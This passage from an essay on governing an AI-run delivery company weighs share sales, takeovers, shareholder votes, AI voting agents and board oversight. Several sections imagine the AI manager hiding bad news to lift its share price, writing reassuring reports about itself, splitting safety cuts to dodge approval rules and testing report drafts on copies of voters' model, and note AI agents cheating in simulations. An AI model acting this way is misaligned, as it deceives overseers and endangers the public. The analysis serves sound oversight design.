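The sellers only need to want to avoid a loss. They don't need to agree on anything or care about good management. This is an unusual advantage, since the boycotts and complaints in earlier sections worked better when people coordinated.

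When ownership is split, each shareholder gains less from working to improve the company directly. If φₐ measures how much the manager's effort adds to the company's value and φ_b how much the shareholders' own efforts add, the best number of large shareholders is (φₐ − φ_b)/φ_b. When the manager's effort is four times as productive as theirs, the best number is three. Actual numbers are not far from this. Of 1,240 American companies studied in 2001, 70% had at least two shareholders with 5% or more, and 26% had at least four.

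### Who knows enough to sell

Shareholders need a reason to research a firm before deciding whether to sell. In Edmans and Manso's model, three competing shareholders each make less than a third of the trading profit that one would make alone, so if research is expensive, some won't do it. Ferrow's million small shareholders certainly won't. An AI manager may make the research harder, because a fund can't question it informally about its plans, and outsiders have no right to read its records. A fund might still learn a lot by using its own AI to examine the company's prices, deliveries and accounts.

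*The Wall Street walk when blockholders compete for flows* (Dasgupta and Piacentino, 2015) shows that a professional fund manager's threat to sell is less credible when funds compete for clients' money. A fund that sells a large holding admits that it chose badly, and its clients may leave. The threat is more credible when fund managers have more of their own money at stake.

But nervous clients can also strengthen the threat of selling. In Cvijanovic, Dasgupta and Zachariadis's *The Wall Street Stampede*, funds whose clients can withdraw money at any time react strongly when an informed shareholder sells. One sale can set off several more, so the firm's manager has more reason to fear the first.

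Selling shares puts pressure on a firm only if the sellers know something that is bad for its owners too. If a fund found out early that Ferrow had dropped its brake inspections, it would expect profits to rise by $40 million a year. Unless it also expected expensive lawsuits, it would want to buy. If someone sells her shares out of concern for pedestrians, traders who understand her reasons will see a chance to buy at a small discount. The threat to sell can therefore discourage waste, but it does little to prevent harm to outsiders.

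### A manager that owns nothing

The chief executive gave up his headquarters only because he owned shares. In Edmans and Manso's model, the manager's effort is

φₐ × α × I/(I + 1) − 1,

where α is the fraction of the company he owns. If α is zero, he makes no effort at all, however many informed shareholders are ready to sell. (The formula then gives a negative number, which means zero.)

An AI manager normally has no shares, no salary and no retirement to pay for, so α is zero. It still works toward whatever goal its training and instructions give it, but a fall in the share price gives it no reason to act differently unless the price affects that goal.

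Ferrow's directors and remaining executives may still care about the share price, since they may own shares, and a fall could make them look into what the AI manager is doing and change its instructions. The threat to sell then works by influencing the people who supervise the AI, so it fails if nobody does. Even capable directors have to find the fault first, because they can't tell from a falling share price what is wrong.

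### Putting the share price in the instructions

Ferrow's board could tell the AI manager to maximize the share price, which would give it an artificial version of α. This has some appeal because a share price combines the opinions of many people, some of whom know things the AI manager doesn't, and reflects expected profits years ahead. An AI manager that sells $5 deliveries for $4 to raise revenue would see the price fall and have a reason to stop.

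The instruction would make the brakes worse, though, because the AI manager would drop the inspections sooner. If Ferrow has 100 million shares and investors value each dollar of yearly profit at $10, the extra $40 million a year from dropping the inspections would add $400 million to the company's value, or $4 to a $50 share.

An AI manager would also have a reason to manipulate the share price. If it handled the accounts and drafted the announcements, it could postpone a repair bill, bury bad news in a long report or spend cash on share buybacks just before the board checked its performance. Human executives with share options do such things too, but they can go to prison for fraud. Some AI agents cheated even when running simulated vending machines, and an AI trying to raise a share price would have many more ways to deceive.

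Averaging the share price over a long period would reduce the gain from hiding bad news. Suppose the AI manager can hide a repair bill for six months and keep the price 5% too high until the truth comes out. If the board looks only at the price on December 31, the trick can raise the measured price by the full 5%. If the board uses a five-year average, the trick raises it by only 0.5%, and a later fall in investors' trust may lower the average by more than that. The board should also have someone other than the AI manager prepare the accounts. With both precautions, a price target might be a reasonable guard against waste, but it should never be the AI manager's only goal.

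### Takeovers

Exit can lead to new management through a takeover. If bad management pushes a company's share price down, a bidder can buy most of the shares cheaply, replace the management and profit when the price recovers. The shareholders who sell don't need to persuade anyone, because the bidder acquires their control rights and uses them.

A takeover works on an AI manager whether or not the manager cares about the share price or its own future, as long as the bidder can replace it or change its instructions.

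Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argue that a badly run company with many small shareholders may be safe from takeover because they have reason not to sell. Suppose Ferrow's shares trade at $50, and a bidder could make them worth $80 by spending $200 million on better management. The bidder offers $60. A small shareholder knows that her decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds without her, she keeps a share worth $80, so she refuses to sell for $60. The other shareholders do the same, and the bid fails.

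The bidder can succeed by offering $80, but then she makes nothing on the shares she buys and loses her $200 million. She can profit only from shares she bought before anyone knew about her plans. If she already owned 10 million, a tenth of the company, she would gain $300 million on them and end up $100 million ahead. With half as many, she would lose $50 million. The other shareholders would collect nearly all of the $3 billion improvement without doing anything.

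A bigger possible improvement can make a takeover less profitable. *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019) gives an example of a worthless company and a shareholder who owns a tenth of it. She can raise its value to 100 at a cost of 7, or to 200 at a cost of 20. Once she owned half, she would choose the larger improvement, because she would keep half of the extra 100 and pay only 13 more. The other shareholders foresee this and won't sell at a price that values the company below 200. Her original tenth gains 20, but the improvement costs her 20, so she makes no profit. If she campaigned for the smaller improvement without buying more shares, she would make 3.

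The problem is sometimes less severe. *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?* (Holmstrom and Nalebuff, 1992) shows that a bidder may keep a significant part of the gain when shareholders have large and unequal holdings. As Grossman and Hart suggest, a company's charter can also let a successful bidder withhold some of the gains from shareholders who refused to sell. Alternatively, the board can agree to a merger, which then binds every shareholder. Burkart and Lee find that investors may therefore do better by pressing the board to sell the whole company than by bidding for it themselves. An AIC under Delaware's draft would avoid the problem because its one owner must sell everything or nothing.

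### Defenses, and what a bidder would do with the company

Managers can often make an unwanted takeover very expensive. If a bidder buys more than a set fraction of the company without the board's approval, a poison pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a steep discount, which shrinks the bidder's stake. A staggered board, in which only some directors come up for election each year, can make a bidder wait for control. If a founder holds most of the votes, no outsider can take over the company without the founder's consent.

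The board decides whether to use these defenses, but directors who depend on an AI manager may also ask it whether an offer is fair. If its instructions give it a reason to keep running the company, it would have the same conflict of interest as a human chief executive.

Replacing an AI manager could be much cheaper than replacing a human management team, especially if the trouble lies in its instructions. If fixing Ferrow cost $20 million instead of $200 million, a bidder who started with 1% of the shares would gain $30 million on them, more than the fix would cost. But she would have to be fairly sure, from outside the firm, that the fix would work, and the existing board could make such a cheap fix without her.

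A takeover changes a firm's conduct in whatever way makes the bidder money. It could stop Ferrow from selling deliveries below cost, but bidders have no financial reason to bring back brake inspections. If Ferrow were still inspecting its vans, a bidder could even buy it, stop the inspections and add $4 to the value of every share.

Heavy divestment could help the people who care least about the harm a company does. Van Binsbergen asked Knowledge at Wharton to imagine that divestment pushed a dirty company's share price down to a dollar. The chief executive, perhaps the person who cares least, could then buy the whole company and keep all its profits.

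### Refusing new money

Selling an existing share takes no money from the company, but refusing to buy a new one can. In its first sale of shares to the public, 980 million Anthropic shares were offered at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of them, worth $79.4 billion before fees, and earlier investors sold the other 24 million, worth $2 billion. Refusing to buy a share withheld $83 from Anthropic only if the company, rather than an earlier investor, was selling it. The banks then bought another 147 million shares from the company, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on November 20. Investors who have since sold shares on the stock exchange have taken no money from Anthropic.

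Even a refusal to buy new shares matters only if nobody else buys them. Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing to fund a profitable project usually changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in. Anthropic's IPO fits this view. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares above its proposed range, so a few investors who stayed away on principle would have been easy to replace.

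OpenAI had a harder time raising money. In September 2026 investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI later sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but reduced its plans after AI shares fell sharply. By November 12 it had raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

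The lower price cost OpenAI's existing owners fairly little. At $1.25 trillion, $15 billion buys 1.2% of the company, compared with 1% at the $1.5 trillion it had wanted, a difference worth about $2.5 billion. Raising less money than planned could matter more. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, notes that the company has promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers. It raised $122 billion in March, so it will probably need to raise more from investors unless its revenue grows extremely fast.

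These investors had bargaining power, but the reports describe them using it only to get a better price. Nothing suggests they asked OpenAI to change its conduct. The bargaining shows that investors can deny an AI company the money it wants, but it does not yet show that they would do so for other people's sake.

Suppose the depots Ferrow wants to build with the $1 billion would earn $60 million a year after all costs, including the return that investors normally require. If everyone able to provide the money insisted on brake inspections, Ferrow would accept, because it would give up $40 million a year to gain $60 million. But if less scrupulous investors offered the money without inspections, for a return one percentage point higher, Ferrow would pay them the extra $10 million a year and keep the $40 million.

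Investors can also pay for things that would otherwise lose money, which Berk and van Binsbergen think is much more likely to make a difference. A foundation could give Ferrow $40 million a year to inspect its brakes and so prevent $100 million of harm. Society would gain more than the foundation spent, but the AI manager might learn to drop other safety checks and wait for someone to pay for them.

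Investors who refuse to provide new money will probably have more influence over companies that develop AI models than over companies run by them. A delivery company with steady profits can buy vans out of its earnings, and an AI-run shop may need only a few thousand dollars to start. Developers need tens of billions at a time. Investors who want safer AI managers may therefore have their best chance of getting them when a developer next raises money, and a much smaller chance once its profits can pay for its data centers.

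## Votes by many small shareholders

A shareholder who sells her Ferrow shares gives her votes to the buyer. If she keeps the shares, she can vote to bring back the brake inspections, but she has very few of the votes. Ferrow has a million shareholders, and the average one owns 100 shares, worth $5,000 in total.

### Why small shareholders rarely study a vote

Suppose Ferrow's AI manager is selling deliveries below cost, and a proposal to stop this would add $50 million, or 1%, to the company's value. The average shareholder would gain $50. She needs two hours, which she values at $50, to find out whether the proposal makes sense. If her vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the result, her expected gain from voting the right way is a twentieth of a cent.

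Even if every shareholder studied the question, it wouldn't help much. A million shareholders who each spent $50 worth of time would use up the whole $50 million. It is far cheaper for a few people to study the question for the rest, but nobody has much reason to volunteer.

The ballots are also long. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes one with proposals on visas for foreign workers, human rights in Gaza, child safety, climate goals and the company's share structure, among other things.

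The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this problem famous in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that as American companies sold shares to more and more people, ownership became so scattered that managers who owned few shares ended up in control. An AI manager normally owns no shares, so ownership and control are completely separate in a company it runs.

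### Why a small shareholder might vote for strangers

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, are much more hopeful about small shareholders, at least when the vote is about harm to outsiders. Their model has many identical firms that pollute, and three quantities matter most:

- h is the harm that one dirty firm does to other people.
- δ is what it costs the firm to clean up, which comes out of its profits.
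- λ is the weight an investor puts on other people's welfare when she makes a decision. At λ = 0 she is completely selfish, and at λ = 0.1 she treats a stranger's dollar like ten cents of her own.

A clean-up is worthwhile for society if h is greater than δ. Investors vote as if their own vote decided the result, because it matters only then.

A person who owns a whole firm pays the full cleanup cost δ herself but counts only a fraction λ of the harm h, so she cleans up only if λh > δ. If h = 400, δ = 100 and λ = 0.1, she compares 40 with 100 and leaves the firm dirty, although society would be 300 better off if she cleaned it up.

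Now suppose that r investors each own an equal slice, 1/r, of every firm. If one firm cleans up, each investor loses only δ/r, and the other shareholders lose the rest. She votes for the clean-up if

−δ/r + λ × [h − (1 − 1/r)δ] > 0.

With 1,000 investors, her own loss is 0.1. The net benefit to everyone else is 400 − 99.9 = 300.1, and a tenth of that is about 30, so she votes yes. As the number of investors grows, the first term disappears and the condition becomes λ(h − δ) > 0. Anyone with a λ above zero then votes for a clean-up exactly when it is worthwhile.

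This investor votes differently from the sole owner because the vote makes all the other shareholders pay their part, much as a tax would, and not because she is kinder. With these numbers, a shareholder who owned more than a third of the firm would vote against the clean-up.

At Ferrow, the inspections would cost the average shareholder $40 a year and make society $60 million better off. She would vote for them even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only a ten-thousandth of a cent. Caring about strangers can also give her a reason to study the proposal. If her λ is 0.1 and her vote again has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the result, one year of inspections is worth an expected $60 to her, which is more than her two hours cost. (If she expects a landslide, the chance is far smaller and she might as well stay in bed.)

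### The DuPont example

Broccardo and colleagues apply the model to a 1984 decision by the chemical company DuPont. The company chose to keep releasing PFOA, a toxic chemical, into the Ohio River instead of spending $19 million on incineration, which would have prevented $350 million of harm.

The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. In the model, they would vote for it only if their λ was above about 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would lose 19 cents, so almost any concern for others would be enough to make them vote for it. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the real decision.

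Economists usually like large shareholders because they have a reason to watch the managers. But when a company harms outsiders, a large shareholder may be worse than many small ones because she bears so much of the cost of stopping. This raises a concern about Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, which gives each company exactly one owner. If that owner is a person, she bears the shareholders' whole cost of stopping, as did the sole owner who left the firm dirty.

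Voters must also weigh the cost to other shareholders. If they care about the harm but ignore that cost, they will vote for clean-ups that cost more than they are worth. When they vote on every company at once, their combined losses are no longer tiny, and people who mind each further dollar lost more than the last may instead reject worthwhile clean-ups.

### Why the same people would not sell

In the model, investors can also refuse to hold shares in dirty firms. This lowers the share price, which leads some managers to clean up. But selfish investors buy more of the cheaper shares, so if half of all investors divest, fewer than half the firms clean up.

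An investor who divests also gives up the higher return on dirty shares, and nobody shares that cost with her. She is willing to do so only if

(λh − δ)(N − δ/k) + (μδ/k)(2λh − δ) ≥ δ²/(2k).

Here N is the number of firms per investor, μ is the fraction of investors who divest, and k measures how far share prices must fall before other investors will hold more. The model assumes N is greater than δ/k.

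If λh is less than δ, the first term is negative, so the second has to be larger than the right-hand side. The second term is largest when everybody divests and μ = 1. Even then, it is large enough only if 2λh − δ > δ/2, that is, if λh > ¾δ. So if λh is below ¾δ even for the most caring investor, nobody divests and no firm cleans up.

The table shows what happens with h = 400 and δ = 100 if every investor has the same λ.

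| λ | One owner decides | Many small shareholders vote | Investors may divest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays dirty | Stays dirty | Nobody does |
| 0.1 | Stays dirty | Cleans up | Nobody does |
| 0.2 | Stays dirty | Cleans up | Possible |
| 0.3 | Cleans up | Cleans up | Possible |

At λ = 0.1, λh is 40, below the 75 that divestment requires, so the investors would all keep their dirty shares even though they would all vote for the clean-up.

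### When most investors are selfish

Broccardo and colleagues find that if most investors care only about money, the ranking reverses and exit does better than voice, although neither generally gives the best result for society. Suppose 40% of investors have a λ of 0.3 and the rest have a λ of zero. The concerned investors lose every vote by 60 to 40, but if they divest together they may get some firms to clean up.

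Exit can also make things worse. If a clean-up costs 100 and prevents only 90 of harm, a majority vote rejects it. But investors with a λ of 0.9 might still divest, because λh is 81, above the threshold of 75, and some firms would then spend the 100. Each investor weighs the cost of her own divestment against the harm it prevents, and ignores the firms' clean-up costs.

### Shareholders have to know about the harm

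Everyone in the model knows h, but Ferrow's shareholders would have to learn about the brakes from the company, whose AI manager stopped the inspections and may also draft the company's reports. Broccardo and colleagues accept that companies probably know more than their investors and that managers may not want to share what they know.

This is a good reason for shareholders to ask for information before they ask for a change in conduct, and many proposals about AI ask for a report. But Ferrow's AI manager could write a reassuring report about itself in seconds. Shareholders would learn much more by asking for an outside inspection of 500 vans.

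### The American rules on proposals

The model also assumes that the vote is binding. Shareholder proposals in the United States usually aren't binding, although companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). There is some evidence that this pressure works. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study that found that factories released less toxic pollution and greenhouse gas after environmental activists targeted their owners with proposals.

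That pressure works on human directors, who dislike bad publicity and may fear losing their board seats. An AI manager has no seat to lose, so an advisory vote affects Ferrow's vans only if the directors turn it into an instruction.

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets, governs shareholder proposals. It requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials, the voting papers it sends to all shareholders. A shareholder qualifies if she has held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The average Ferrow shareholder could submit a proposal after three years. However, the company may leave out proposals about its ordinary business, and Ferrow would probably argue that brake maintenance is ordinary business.

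In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot. The comment period ended on November 20, and the SEC had not held a final vote by December 1. That day the shareholder activist James McRitchie (2026) published *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, which objects that the SEC expects companies to save $39.6 million a year but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule.

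The SEC also wants to change how votes are cast on proposals that a company leaves off its ballot but shareholders raise at the meeting. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), management could cast other shareholders' votes on such a proposal if it briefly described the proposal and let them opt out by ticking a box. Shareholders who rarely read their voting papers will seldom opt out.

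States may set much higher thresholds. A 2025 Texas law allows companies to require shareholders to hold $1 million or 3% of the shares, whichever is less (Gramitto Ricci and Sautter 2026, *Corporate Disenfranchisement*). Among American families that own stock directly, the median holding is worth $15,000. Reaching $1 million would take 200 average Ferrow shareholders, who would also have to solicit the holders of 67% of the shares.

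SEC staff largely stopped judging disputes over the exclusion of shareholder proposals in November 2025, but companies have not excluded a larger share so far. They left out 22% of proposals in 2026, compared with 24% the year before, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has promised to keep accepting proposals for now, whatever the SEC does.

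### How investors have voted on AI

Proposals about AI at large companies have attracted some support but almost always lost. In 2024, requests for more disclosure about the use of AI won over a third of the votes at Apple and over 40% at Netflix. In 2025, over 26% of votes at Microsoft favored a report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. That figure comes from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which campaigns for the proposal. Microsoft's shareholders vote on the proposal again on December 8, 2026.

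Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counted eight shareholder proposals about AI in the spring of 2026, at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The one at IBM won 2.4% of the vote. Walmart's investors rejected a request for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026).

Even very large investors have lost shareholder votes. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Norway's state investment fund supported a proposal on how Google's parent company, Alphabet, monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Investors managing $1.15 trillion were pressing for the same thing, but every shareholder proposal at Alphabet's meeting failed.

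Other subjects did little better. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, a significant decline, and that no environmental proposal won one in 2025 or 2026. The average proposal still won 27.9% of the votes, the highest level in recent years, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026).

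These results seem to be evidence against the idea that most investors are at least slightly concerned about others. But in 2021, 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority, up from 3% in 2016. It seems unlikely that millions of people became more concerned about others in five years and then less concerned in the next five. Fund managers cast many of the votes, and their policies can change much faster than their clients' values. Some of the losing proposals may also have been vague or not worth the cost.

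### When a founder has most of the votes

Unequal voting shares can make ordinary shareholders' views irrelevant. At Alphabet, one class of stock carries ten votes per share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, a data company's analysis of the results, calculates that insiders have 58.9% of the votes with 6.9% of the shares. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31% support, but the analysis estimates it would have won 96% without the ten-vote shares.

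Meta's investors voted on ten shareholder proposals in 2026, including ones on AI data usage and voting rights. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that all ten failed by wide margins. Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of Meta's votes, according to Renta's *Who Will Control AI?* (2025). Anthropic's founders keep their majority through a single special share. Campaigners say 56% of investors in the software company Palantir who were not insiders voted for an assessment of its effects on human rights.

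Broccardo and colleagues suggest that founders may adopt unequal votes because they foresee that shareholders will later vote for expensive clean-ups. But in their model, unequal votes can also lead to a clean-up. Suppose a founder has 59% of the votes but only 7% of the shares in the firm with h = 400 and δ = 100. She bears only 7 of the cost, so she votes for the clean-up if her λ is above about 0.02, whereas a sole owner would need a λ above 0.25. However, because she controls the vote, a founder whose λ is zero can block the clean-up no matter how much the other shareholders care.

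### Carrying out the result

If Ferrow's shareholders won a binding vote for nightly brake inspections, a human manager who disagreed could delay for months, while the board could add the inspections to an AI manager's instructions the same afternoon. In this respect, an AI-run company might be easier to steer.

But the AI manager still has to do what the shareholders meant. If its main goal is profit, it might count a two-second photo of each wheel as an inspection. The instruction should list what a mechanic must check, and someone who doesn't report to the AI manager should examine a sample of the vans. The vote has no effect unless someone at Ferrow can overrule the AI manager in practice.

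A takeover could also reverse the result. Suppose Ferrow's shares are worth $50 with inspections and $54 without them. A bidder offers $52 a share and says that if she gets more than half the shares, she will force the remaining shareholders to sell for $51. Small shareholders can't stop the bid by refusing, so they sell even if they voted for the inspections. The bidder then drops the inspections and makes $2 a share. Broccardo and colleagues point out that poison pills and court decisions now make it hard to buy an American company when most of its shareholders object, so these defenses may help preserve the inspections and protect pedestrians.

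### Letting a fund do the voting

Many small investors own shares through index funds. These funds can't sell a company's shares just because they dislike its conduct, so voting is one of the few ways they can influence it. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three biggest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies.

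A fund manager with that many votes can easily decide a close result, so it has a much better reason to study a proposal than a person with 100 shares. But most of the benefit goes to its clients. Suppose a manager's funds own 8% of Ferrow and charge clients 0.05% a year. A proposal that adds $50 million to Ferrow's value makes the clients $4 million richer, and the manager earns an extra $2,000 a year in fees. That might pay an analyst for a couple of days. Rival funds that own Ferrow get the same benefit without paying the analyst.

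Since 2003 the SEC has required fund managers to adopt policies for voting in their clients' best interests, but the managers often don't know what their clients want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes programs in which the big managers let clients choose from a list of voting policies, such as one that favors environmental goals or one based on religious principles. Only 2% of eligible investors took part in Vanguard's pilot, as one would expect if choosing a policy takes an evening and has almost no effect.

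Another plan is to select about 150 investors at random, let them question experts and have them write voting guidelines for the fund. Each member would have enough influence to make thinking about the issues worthwhile. The group would probably be good at weighing profit against safety in general, but it couldn't study every company's safety measures.

Someone also has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "green fund" that would do this for a fee. If each proposal costs c, an investor joins when her λ is greater than c/(h − δ). With h = 400, δ = 100 and c = 1, she needs a λ of just over 0.003. This is much lower than the λ needed for divestment, but joining only helps if most other shareholders will vote yes.

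### Proxy advisers

Funds that own shares in thousands of companies often buy advice on how to vote. Proxy advisers study each ballot once and sell their recommendations to many investors, which avoids much duplicated work. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, traces the idea to activists such as Robert Monks, who thought scattered ownership had protected managers from challenge. She argues that the advice gradually replaced the judgment it was supposed to support.

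Recommendations from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a leading adviser on shareholder votes, were associated with sharp differences in voting results in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Investors may have favored the same proposals anyway, so this doesn't prove that ISS changed the results. But if many funds follow one adviser, one analyst's mistake can affect votes at hundreds of companies.

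Some investors are now replacing the advisers with AI. In January 2026, one of America's largest financial institutions announced it would use an internal AI system to guide its votes. Sadowsky, who sits on company boards, imagines such a system confusing a board's chair with someone of the same name who was involved in a scandal. The board would learn that something had gone wrong only when it saw the votes. Human analysts make such mistakes too, but a company can usually phone the analyst to correct them.

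### AI agents that vote for small shareholders

Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns her views and votes accordingly. It could start with an interview, explain its votes and let her correct it. In their formula, an investor's weight is her share of the money in the fund:

vᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Here sᵢ is the amount investor i has invested. The AI estimates the probability πᵢ that she would support a proposal, and the fund adds up vᵢ × πᵢ for all its investors.

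Suppose three people have $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 in a fund, and their AI representatives estimate that they are 20%, 90% and 80% likely, respectively, to support brake inspections. Weighted by investment, the estimated support is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 47%. The fund could cast 47% of its votes for the inspections, or it could follow the majority and cast them all against.

AI greatly reduces the cost of studying a vote. If an agent can read Ferrow's voting papers for ten cents, the shareholder with a λ of 0.1 pays ten cents instead of $50 for an expected $60 of good. Ten cents is still too much for a purely selfish shareholder, whose expected gain was a twentieth of a cent, but her fund could easily pay for one reading and share it with all its clients.

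The idea needs testing with real investors. Fulay and colleagues warn that language models may predict some groups' views less accurately than others', and that people may stop paying attention once an AI votes for them. The second risk seems small here, since most small shareholders don't vote now. Fulay and colleagues also suggest that an AI could predict how an investor would vote if she had time to study the question. But it would be very hard to tell whether such a prediction was right, and a fund could use it to justify votes its clients disliked.

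### When similar AI systems run the company and vote on it

Having many voters is useful partly because they make different mistakes. Suppose nine AI systems each control an equal share of Ferrow's votes, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the missing inspections. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority overlooks them is about 2%. If all nine use the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%.

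The problem is worse if Ferrow's AI manager also uses that model. The manager may have dropped the inspections because it misjudged the risk of worn brakes, and the voting agents would then probably make the same mistake. A million shareholders would appear to have approved the decision, but in effect one model would have approved its own work.

The AI manager could also exploit the similarity. It could write 500 versions of its annual report, show each one to a separate copy of the voters' model and publish the version that wins the most votes. Human executives also rehearse for investors, but they can't practice on exact copies of them.

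All of this could happen without the systems coordinating. Fulay and colleagues compare the danger to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated traders worsened a sudden fall in share prices by reacting to one another. A change to one widely used voting model could similarly swing votes at thousands of companies overnight.

Using models from different suppliers would help, though they could still miss the same things if they were trained on similar data. Giving the models different information would probably help more. Even nine excellent models will miss the brake problem if they can read only Ferrow's own report, while a much weaker one could find it in the mechanics' records or the insurers' accident claims.

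## Board seats

Ferrow's shareholders have to vote based on what the company tells them, but a director can ask to see the mechanics' records. Delaware law lets a director inspect a company's books for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and go to court if the company refuses. Shareholders can request records too, but they usually get much less.

Directors can also act on what they find. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so at Ferrow it chooses the AI manager and approves the manager's instructions. It declares dividends, issues new shares and can stop a merger by not approving it. It can also order the company to start or stop almost any legal activity, including brake inspections.

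### One seat, three seats or four

A director has these powers only as part of a group. Boards normally decide by a majority of the directors at a meeting, as long as enough of them attend. The table assumes a board of seven.

| Seats | What their holders can do |
|---|---|
| One | Read records, question management, propose motions and vote |
| Three | Also block any decision for which the company's charter requires five votes |
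| Four | Replace the AI manager or change its instructions, if all four agree |

A lone director has one small veto, because a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents. A more useful power is asking an awkward question and having the answer recorded in the minutes, so that the other directors can't later claim nobody told them about the problem.

Three directors can block a decision only if the rules require more than a simple majority. Suppose Ferrow's charter requires five votes to cut safety spending. Three directors could then keep the brake inspections, but only if the AI manager had to ask the board before dropping them. If it had already dropped them, the three would need a fourth vote to restore the inspections.

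### What the law expects of directors

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, but courts hold them liable only for gross carelessness. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware then allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did.

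The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the company's interests above their own. The company's charter cannot excuse them from damages for breaching this duty. The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, and they must not deliberately ignore that information.

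Shareholders rarely win oversight cases, because they have to prove that directors acted in bad faith. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Brake safety matters about as much to a delivery company as food safety did to Blue Bell, so Ferrow's directors would take a serious legal risk if they heard about brakes only from the AI manager.

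This duty protects pedestrians only indirectly. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company, while an injured pedestrian has to sue Ferrow itself. Directors may not knowingly let the company break a safety law, even when doing so would be profitable. But if no law requires nightly inspections, a court would probably treat dropping them as an ordinary business decision.

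### Relying on a report that the AI wrote

Directors can't check everything. Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Legislators wrote this rule with people in mind. An AI manager is not an employee, and it is doubtful whether it could count as an expert. But its maintenance log is a company record, so directors could reasonably argue that they may rely on it.

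Directors would have a weaker argument if the AI manager were their only source of information. Suppose it deletes brake inspections from the maintenance schedule, then reports that every van meets the schedule. The report is true, but directors can't learn from it whether the brakes are safe. They should expect this sort of problem if they know that the same system wrote the schedule, carried it out and reported on it.

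Human managers mislead boards too, but a board usually also hears from a finance chief, a lawyer and an auditor, who may know the truth and may even dislike the chief executive. If one AI system does all these jobs, nobody is left to contradict it. Ferrow's board therefore needs at least one regular report that the AI manager can't write or edit.

### Can seven people supervise an AI manager?

If Ferrow's directors met eight times a year for six hours and spent ten minutes on each decision, they would review 288 decisions a year. An AI manager that makes 10,000 decisions a day makes 3.65 million a year, so the board would review about one in 12,700.

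The board therefore has to govern mostly through rules about what the AI manager must bring to it. These rules are easy to get wrong. If Ferrow's board requires its approval for any cut in safety spending above $1 million, the AI manager can drop the inspections at 50 depots one at a time, saving $800,000 at each, without asking. A better rule would apply the limit to the year's total cuts and also require approval for any change in how often a mechanic checks a van.

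The time directors take to act is a smaller problem than the time they take to find out about the missing inspections, which could easily be a year. The missing inspections do about $2 million of harm a week. Once the directors knew, waiting for their next regular meeting would take just over three weeks on average and cost about $6 million, but they could also hold an emergency call the same afternoon.

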